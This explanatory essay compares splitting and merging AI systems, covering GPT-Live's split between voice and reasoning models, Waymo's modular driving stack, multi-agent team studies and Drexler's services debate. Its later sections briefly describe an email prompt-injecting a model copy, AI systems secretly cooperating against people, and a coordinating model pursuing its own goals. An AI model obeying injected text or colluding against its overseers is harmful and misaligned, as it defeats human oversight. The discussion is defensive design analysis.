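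Speed was the main reason for this split. A single model that both talks and reasons keeps the user waiting while it reasons. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, a single speech model from OpenAI, starts speaking after 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning and after 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. The split also lets OpenAI replace the reasoning model without replacing the voice model, much as a team can release one microservice without releasing the others.

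The same redesign also merged turn detection into GPT-Live's voice model, which now decides when the user has finished speaking. Earlier versions used a tiny separate model, called a turn detector, to guess this.

Agora, which sells real-time networks for voice products, tested all three versions on one iPhone, with 30 trials per condition, for *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026).

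| ChatGPT voice system | Median time until the first sound | Stopped talking because of background speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three models | about 5 seconds | 30 of 30 times |
| One speech model with a turn detector | about 1.3 seconds | 20 of 30 times |
| Voice model with a separate reasoning model | about 1.1 seconds | 0 of 30 times |

These times include the phone and the network, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's 320 milliseconds. The median barely changed between the second and third systems, but the slowest tenth of responses took at least 2.3 seconds with the second and about 1.2 seconds with the third. However, GPT-Live's first sound may be only "let me check that", and Agora did not measure how long the real answer took. GPT-Live was also half a second slower to stop when a user interrupted it on purpose.

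The scores on hard questions rose much more. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports OpenAI's results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-Live scored 84.2 percent and the single speech model scored 45.3 percent. On BrowseComp, which tests web searches for obscure facts, the scores were 75.2 and 0.7 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because GPT-5.5 is also a much stronger model than the one it replaced for these questions.

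The new boundary made some other work harder. ChatGPT's screen and parts of its safety software still rely on separate messages from the user and the assistant, so a server has to reconstruct them from overlapping speech and revise the newest message as more sound arrives.

OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers in September 2026. They can pair it with other models and tools, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Version 1.1 followed on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Some developers still prefer a chain of separate models. How It Ships' *Agent in the middle* describes developers who considered GPT-Live but decided against it because they would have had to rebuild their assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. They also wanted to send hard questions to a stronger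 model, which GPT-Live's ability to delegate may now allow.

OpenAI divides the hardware behind the voice model for different reasons. A conversation can last longer than the model copy that serves it, because OpenAI starts and stops copies as demand changes. According to Uberti and Malkani, the system prepares a second copy with the current context, runs both for a while and then switches to the second. It does the same to shorten a context that has grown too long. The user hears no gap, and the model's abilities don't depend on which server it runs on.

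### What self-driving cars still keep separate

Early self-driving systems had a separate module for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing a green light. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now prefers fewer, larger models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old approach "modular spaghetti" that developers can't maintain at scale.

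Two competitors say they have gone further in merging their systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the startup Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and that Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular version was much easier to debug, but that it was very hard to write human values into code.

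In end-to-end training, developers adjust the whole system according to how well it drives, instead of training each part for its own job. Waymo does this too, but its system still has three modules:

- A sensor module quickly locates individual objects, such as cars and traffic cones.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic.
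- A decoder combines the information from both and chooses what the car should do.

If the decoder chooses badly during training, the correction passes back through the other two modules, which learn what information to pass to the decoder. In older systems, a programmer chose that information, such as a vehicle's speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo has therefore merged the training but kept a logical boundary between the modules. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that a few large components simplify development, but that there was no consensus on whether there should be only one.

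Keeping the modules apart helps with both speed and safety. The vision-language model is too slow for real-time control, so the sensor module has to react if someone steps out from behind a parked car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the system also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which other software can check as the car drives. A separate validation layer then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk.

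Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", so its design may be less unified than its marketing suggests. Understanding AI found no details of what this part does.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end systems are displacing modular ones as the main engineering and commercial strategy. But the systems it expects to begin broad commercial use in 2026 and 2027 are supervised by a person, and a separate safety check matters more when no one is supervising. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that its mixed design works, but they don't show whether a purely end-to-end design would work as well. The companies' public descriptions don't include a fair comparison, which would train both designs with the same data and sensors.

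### Large models, small models and restricted models

Developers can also divide work between an expensive model and a cheaper one. ChatGPT's free users get a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default. It passes questions only to the fast version of GPT-5.5, while paying customers can choose longer reasoning. Cost probably explains the difference, although OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

Coding tools have partly reversed such a division. In some earlier tools, a large model described a change and a small model rewrote the file. Arize's *Evaluating the Hype* quotes Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, as saying that this often failed because the small model misread even slightly ambiguous instructions. To avoid these errors, a single model now more often decides on the change and makes it.

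Waymo uses small models without this problem. It first trains a large "teacher" model, then uses it to train a smaller "student" that can run on the car's computer. The two models are specialised to run in different places, but they don't have to exchange instructions while the car is driving.

A company can also sell one model as two products. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in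 fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic divided the products for safety, and they differ in permissions rather than abilities, like two processes that run the same program with different rights.

The safeguards also redirected questions that touched on certain risky topics from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless questions. Both models were general-purpose, and Anthropic chose between them based on the risk of the question rather than the models' expertise.

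### Ten thousand copies of one model

Some products divide a task among parallel runs of a model without the customer seeing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents, all running an unreleased model, proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours.

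OpenAI's researchers helped organise the agents. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and told them the result. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

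The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 2.7 million messages, or one message for about every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did a lot of work between messages. If all the tokens came from 10,000 agents, each wrote about 13 million on average. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is plausible, because Axios reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 that month, which would put the cost of 130 billion tokens at $6.5 million.

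Speed is the clearest benefit of using so many agents. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would need about 100 years to do the same amount of work. However, much of that work may have gone into approaches that failed. OpenAI published no comparison with one agent or a smaller group, so it is unclear how many agents were needed.

### One agent against several on the same budget

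Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
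- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange messages directly.

Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the average share of tasks they completed. Some figures for independent and centralised teams are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

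| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Teams did best on financial analysis because its parts are largely independent. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the last. A single agent took three steps to make a stone wall. It looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already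 see the inventory.

Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than single agents on web research (34.7 percent) and office tasks (66.4 percent). Averaged over all task sets and team structures, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Teams also took many more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues report that single agents completed about three times as many tasks per token as centralised or decentralised teams, and five times as many as hybrid ones. Those ratios are only a rough guide to token use, because they are hard to reconcile with equal token budgets, under which similar scores should mean similar efficiency.

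The researchers suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If that is right, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve. But the decentralised teams did better than single agents at office tasks, even though single agents already scored 62.9 percent. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for the small number of task sets, which was six. The researchers tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year old.

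Mixing strong and weak models didn't help much either. Among 13 mixed teams doing web research, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the strong model. The decentralised ones scored 2 points above those strong-only teams, mostly because of their stronger member.

### When the team can spend more

A fixed token budget puts teams at a disadvantage because each agent gets a smaller share as the team grows. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for its own reasoning. That limit did not apply to OpenAI's mathematics agents, each of which had thousands of times as many tokens as a whole team in this experiment.

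In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and delegated searches to helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which worked in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that this team scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent in Anthropic's internal tests. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use was a key factor in performance.

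Some of the gain may therefore have come from more computation rather than from the division. The token figure doesn't settle this, because it is a comparison with an ordinary chat and not with the single agent in the test. Willison (2025), a software developer, had doubted that several agents were worth the complication, but wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind. The aim was quality, and parallel searches suited the task because the agents could read different sources without interfering with one another.

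A newer study of agents that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent working alone used 100,000 tokens and eight working together used 40,000 each, the team would use 320,000. A developer would choose the team only if it finished sooner or produced better software.

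### Many readers, one writer

In 2025, Cognition objected to multi-agent systems for programming, mainly because of lost context. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan compares the messages between agents to a game of telephone. Suppose one agent writes the online shop's basket and another writes payment. The first stores prices in cents without mentioning it, and the second treats them as dollars. A single agent would have its earlier decision in its context.

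This objection applies less to research, where two agents can reach different findings and a third can compare them, than to programming, where conflicting decisions end up in code that has to work together. On software tasks, Kim and colleagues found that all four kinds of team did slightly or clearly worse than a single agent, which fits the objection.

By 2026 Cognition had softened its position. According to gu-log's *context-engineering*, Yan now recommends that several agents advise but only one writes. For example, Cognition uses a separate agent to review Devin's code, and it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. The reviewer has to judge the code without the writer's context. Although missing context causes trouble between two writers, it may help a reviewer, because one that shared all the writer's assumptions would be more likely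 to repeat its mistakes.

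## Where the comparison between software and AI breaks down

The best-known case that advanced AI will stay divided is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Many researchers at the time expected AI development to end in a single agent that could do everything, improve itself and pursue its own goals. Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services instead. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary with the same title, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

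Drexler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability.
2. Customers will keep wanting new services, so someone has to be able to develop them. AI systems that design, train and test other AI systems can do this, and are services themselves.
3. A collection of services that can add any missing service is as general as a general agent.
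4. A general agent would need all the same functions, and its developers would also have to pack them into one self-modifying system. That adds complexity and risk but little value.

He also thought specialisation had lasting advantages. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations hardly depend on one another, so developers can train systems for them in parallel. Coordinating these systems takes only a little of the knowledge each one needs. Combining them into one opaque system would reproduce the same divisions but hide them. He found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

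Drexler argued against autonomous agents, not against large models as such. A model that translates a document and then stops provides a service, however much information about the world it contains.

### The appeal to software engineering

Drexler calls modern software services a model for how complex information services develop, and predicts that AI services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic". He borrows two principles from software, modularity, which means dividing a system by function, and abstraction, which means separating what each part does from how it works inside.

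These principles concern logical boundaries and, like Parnas's criterion, don't specify where the parts run. The mergers at Prime Video and Segment therefore don't count against Drexler, since both companies kept the division in their code. His argument needs the stronger assumption that developers can define clear interfaces between AI abilities without making the system worse.

The principle of abstraction also allows one large model to provide many services, if customers see only what each service does. Drexler instead expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from substantially distinct systems.

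### Gwern, Ngo and Shah

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, criticises a related idea, in which AI systems only give advice and people take all the actions. Suppose a trading program and the person who approves its trades each take half the time of every decision. Even an infinitely fast program would then only double the speed. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/*h*. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

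Gwern adds that systems that act also learn better, because they can choose what to try. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. These are arguments against involving people in every step, but not against dividing a system into services, since autonomous services can pass work directly to one another. Gwern's formula, however, applies to any slow hand-off, including one between two models.

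Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with Drexler over several months, objects to dividing AI into services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system exists. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

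Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. He objected to requiring that people specify or understand the interfaces between modules, though not to modules themselves, because systems that learn their own internal structure usually perform better. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to build them once.

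Shah also expects integrated systems to gradually replace services once there is enough data, computing power and model capacity, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He expects services to come first because developers can build structured systems sooner and with less computing power. In an email that Shah quotes, Drexler replied that general agents only seem more integrated and efficient because people hide their mechanisms in an opaque box and mistake this for simplicity. Shah accepted the point about the opaque box but did not change his forecast.

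Evidence from language models has since supported the critics' view of how developers train abilities. Drexler later acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He thought this weakened his argument about complexity significantly but not decisively. He also noted that developers adapt general models to particular tasks, so general ability makes specialisation easier.

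Drexler has kept the wider proposal. *The Open Agency Model* argues for "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out consequential tasks, instead of one opaque agent. In June 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role. On that view, a general model is one component among others, which fits how ChatGPT's voice system passes hard questions to a reasoning model. But this is weaker than his 2019 prediction, because it no longer rules out a few general models performing most tasks.

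### Merging models can change what they can do

When developers reduced the core-banking platform from nine units to three, they wanted it to do exactly what it had done before. Two AI models that only share a machine also keep their abilities. But a single model trained to do the work of both may be more capable than either, or less capable.

In one of Drexler's examples, a driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball across a road, though children chase balls all the time on playgrounds. Drexler wanted the driving system to use a separate component that had learned about people in many settings. A single network trained on both roads and playgrounds could also apply what it learned on playgrounds to roads, without a developer deciding beforehand that the two were related.

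Joint training can also fail to help. Drexler cites research on how hard it was to transfer learning even between similar games. A reader of Shah's summary suggested testing this by connecting the internal layers of two networks, such as one that plays Mario and one that translates Greek, and seeing how strong the connections become during training. Weak connections would suggest that learning one task does little to help with the other.

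On balance, this difference makes merging more likely in AI than in software. Merging programs can save developers time and money but normally adds no new functions, whereas OpenAI's merged speech model gained the ability to respond to a user's tone of voice.

### Abilities share weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many of its abilities depend on the same weights. Developers of a modular monolith can move the payment module into its own process because they have already defined its interface. A language model has no such interface around translation, so developers who want a separate translation model would have to train one, perhaps on the first model's outputs.

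For the same reason, a change meant to improve one ability can damage another. Suppose 50 services use one model, and each new version has a 5 percent chance of making any given service worse. If the chances are independent, only about 8 percent of new versions leave all 50 services unharmed (0.95^50). The company can leave the affected services on the old version, but it then has to run two models. The shared release of a monolith creates a similar problem, except that programmers can usually find and remove the faulty change in a monolith.

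A network can also have internal divisions that don't work as interfaces. Drexler describes a translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small networks. During training, these networks specialised in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. He took this as evidence that division of labour arises naturally. The example supports Ngo's view at least as well, because the parts learned together and nobody chose what each would do.

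Developers can also train separate services together. A reader of Shah's summary imagined a language service that supports translation, text classification and keyboard correction services, and learns from the errors of all three. Shah answered that the language service's internal representations would become more specialised to those three services and harder for people to interpret. The services would still look separate on a diagram, but an engineer could no longer replace one without retraining or at least retesting the others.

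Shared weights make merging less attractive to anyone who has to change or test one ability separately, and they make a merger harder to reverse. Prime Video's engineers could have separated their detectors again by changing the code around them, but abilities that share weights can't be separated that way. A swing back towards specialised models would therefore probably be slower and more expensive than the equivalent in software.

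### Messages lose context

The basket service sends the payment service a total, which is all that payment needs. The developers decided in advance which fields the message contains, and the network delivers them exactly. An AI model that hands over work in ordinary language has to choose what to mention, often before it is clear what the receiver will need. If each hand-off has a 95 percent chance of preserving an important detail, the detail has an 81 percent chance of surviving four hand-offs (0.95^4). A faster network doesn't help, because the sender left the detail out.

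One model could pass its whole context to another, but the second would have to process it all again, which takes time and computing power. Models can also exchange learned numerical representations, as the modules in Waymo's cars do. These can preserve more than a summary does, but people can't read them directly.

When the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as in Ngo's essay, the context lost between models makes merging more likely than in software. This loss matters much less when one model only needs a short, definite answer from another, such as a delivery date.

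### Training once and paying for every use

Rarely used modules barely slow down a merged program, because code that isn't running takes up memory but almost no processor time. An ordinary neural network, however, uses all its weights to process every word, however easy the question. Designs like the translation system above avoid much of this computation by using only a few of their small networks at a time, but a large model still usually needs more computation per use than a small one.

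Training costs, by contrast, can be shared across services that use the same general model. Suppose a company offers *n* services and customers use each one *u* times. A general model costs *F* to train, *a* to adapt to each service and *g* per use. A specialised model for each service costs *f* to train and *s* per use. The general model is cheaper if *F*/*n* + *a* + *ug* is less than *f* + *us*.

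The table uses invented figures for 100 services. The general model costs $100 million to train, $100,000 to adapt to each service and 1 cent per use. Each specialised model costs $5 million to train and a tenth of a cent per use.

| Uses of each service | General model, cost per service | Specialised model, cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.11 million | $5.00 million |
| 100 million | $2.10 million | $5.10 million |
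| 10 billion | $101.10 million | $15.00 million |

The two cost the same at about 433 million uses. With only 20 services, the general model would never be cheaper, because each service's share of the training cost would already be $5 million.

Drexler argued in 2019 that if *N* agents share what they learn, the training cost per agent falls to 1/*N*. He had in mind agents with similar tasks, such as a fleet of cars, but general models also spread the cost over very different tasks, so his own reasoning favours them.

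A general model can also make specialised ones cheaper by helping to train them. If the company already has the general model and can use it to train a small one for $500,000, the small model recovers that cost after about 44 million uses. Compared with software, costs therefore make merging more likely when developers train a model, and less likely when customers use one service very heavily.

### What carries over from software

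Hand-offs add delay in both fields. In AI systems the delay comes mostly from the models, not the network, but an engineer can use the same calculation to decide whether to keep a boundary. OpenAI's mathematics agents exchanged messages so rarely that merging them would have saved little communication and lost the benefit of parallel work.

The benefit of pooled capacity also carries over to AI, where it favours general models. A server running a general model can answer a question about refunds and then one about deliveries, whereas a server running a specialised refund model must load different weights before it can answer the second. AI services that share a model can therefore share spare capacity, as Segment's destinations did after the merger. As with the destinations, sharing saves much less when demand for all the services rises at once.

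Permissions remain a good reason for separation, because ordinary software around the model can enforce them. Suppose the online shop uses one copy of a model to read customers' emails and another to issue refunds. An email may trick the first copy into following an attacker's instructions, but that copy has no access to the shop's money. But if it can pass any text to the second copy, the same trick may work again, because both copies have the same weaknesses. The shop therefore needs ordinary code between them that accepts only a valid order number and an amount within a limit, much as OpenSSH's privileged monitor accepts only certain requests at certain stages.

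Permissions cannot easily restrict what a model knows. An operating system can keep a process from reading a file, but if a model has learned how to exploit software flaws, every copy of it has that knowledge. A company can filter questions and answers or train the model to refuse, but a service that lacks the knowledge altogether generally needs a model with different weights. To create such models, Drexler proposed limiting the information that developers give each system in training.

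### One model behind many services, or many models

A company that appears to offer many AI services may be running copies of one model, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions, or models that it trained separately. A customer may not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal for oversight, which means checking what AI systems do and stopping them when necessary.

When every service uses the same model, inspectors can concentrate their effort on it. If they find a dangerous tendency in one copy, they know to look for it in the others, and the developer can correct every service with one new version. But the same tendency can also affect every service at once. Besides testing the model, inspectors have to check what each service is allowed to do, because the model's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools. They also have to consider what happens if a restriction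 fails, since even a service that only answers questions about deliveries runs on a model that can do much more.

With separately trained models, inspectors have more systems to examine, but a narrow model may lack dangerous abilities. Different models can also check one another more independently than copies of the same model can. Suppose a reviewing model misses 10 percent of the errors in another model's work. If a second reviewer also misses 10 percent, independently of the first, only 1 percent of the errors go undetected. If the second reviewer is certain to miss half of the errors the first one missed, and has a 10 percent chance of missing each of the rest, 5.5 percent go undetected. A copy of the first reviewer with the same instructions might catch hardly any of the errors the first one missed.

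Drexler considers this independence essential. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he recommends competing proposals, independent reviews and teams that try to break each other's designs, all of which work badly if the participants are effectively the same. In later comments, he argues that deliberate diversity also makes it harder for AI systems to cooperate secretly against people. But two specialised models with different names may share the faults of a general model they were both adapted from, so an inspector needs to know how they were trained.

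Dividing the work among different models also leaves the problem of coordinating them. Ngo expects that a system able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, and could be dangerous if it pursued goals of its own. Drexler quotes a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks that splitting a system into services either loses what is essential to intelligence or leaves a complete general AI inside one of the services. Drexler would divide the coordination among services too, but Ngo doubts that such a system could compete with a unified one.

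If Ngo is right, inspectors should pay most attention to the coordinating model, since it decides what the others work on and may have permission to use all of them. A company could limit that power by requiring approval from a separately trained model before any consequential action. This would require only one additional model, rather than a different one for each service, but each approval would add a hand-off.
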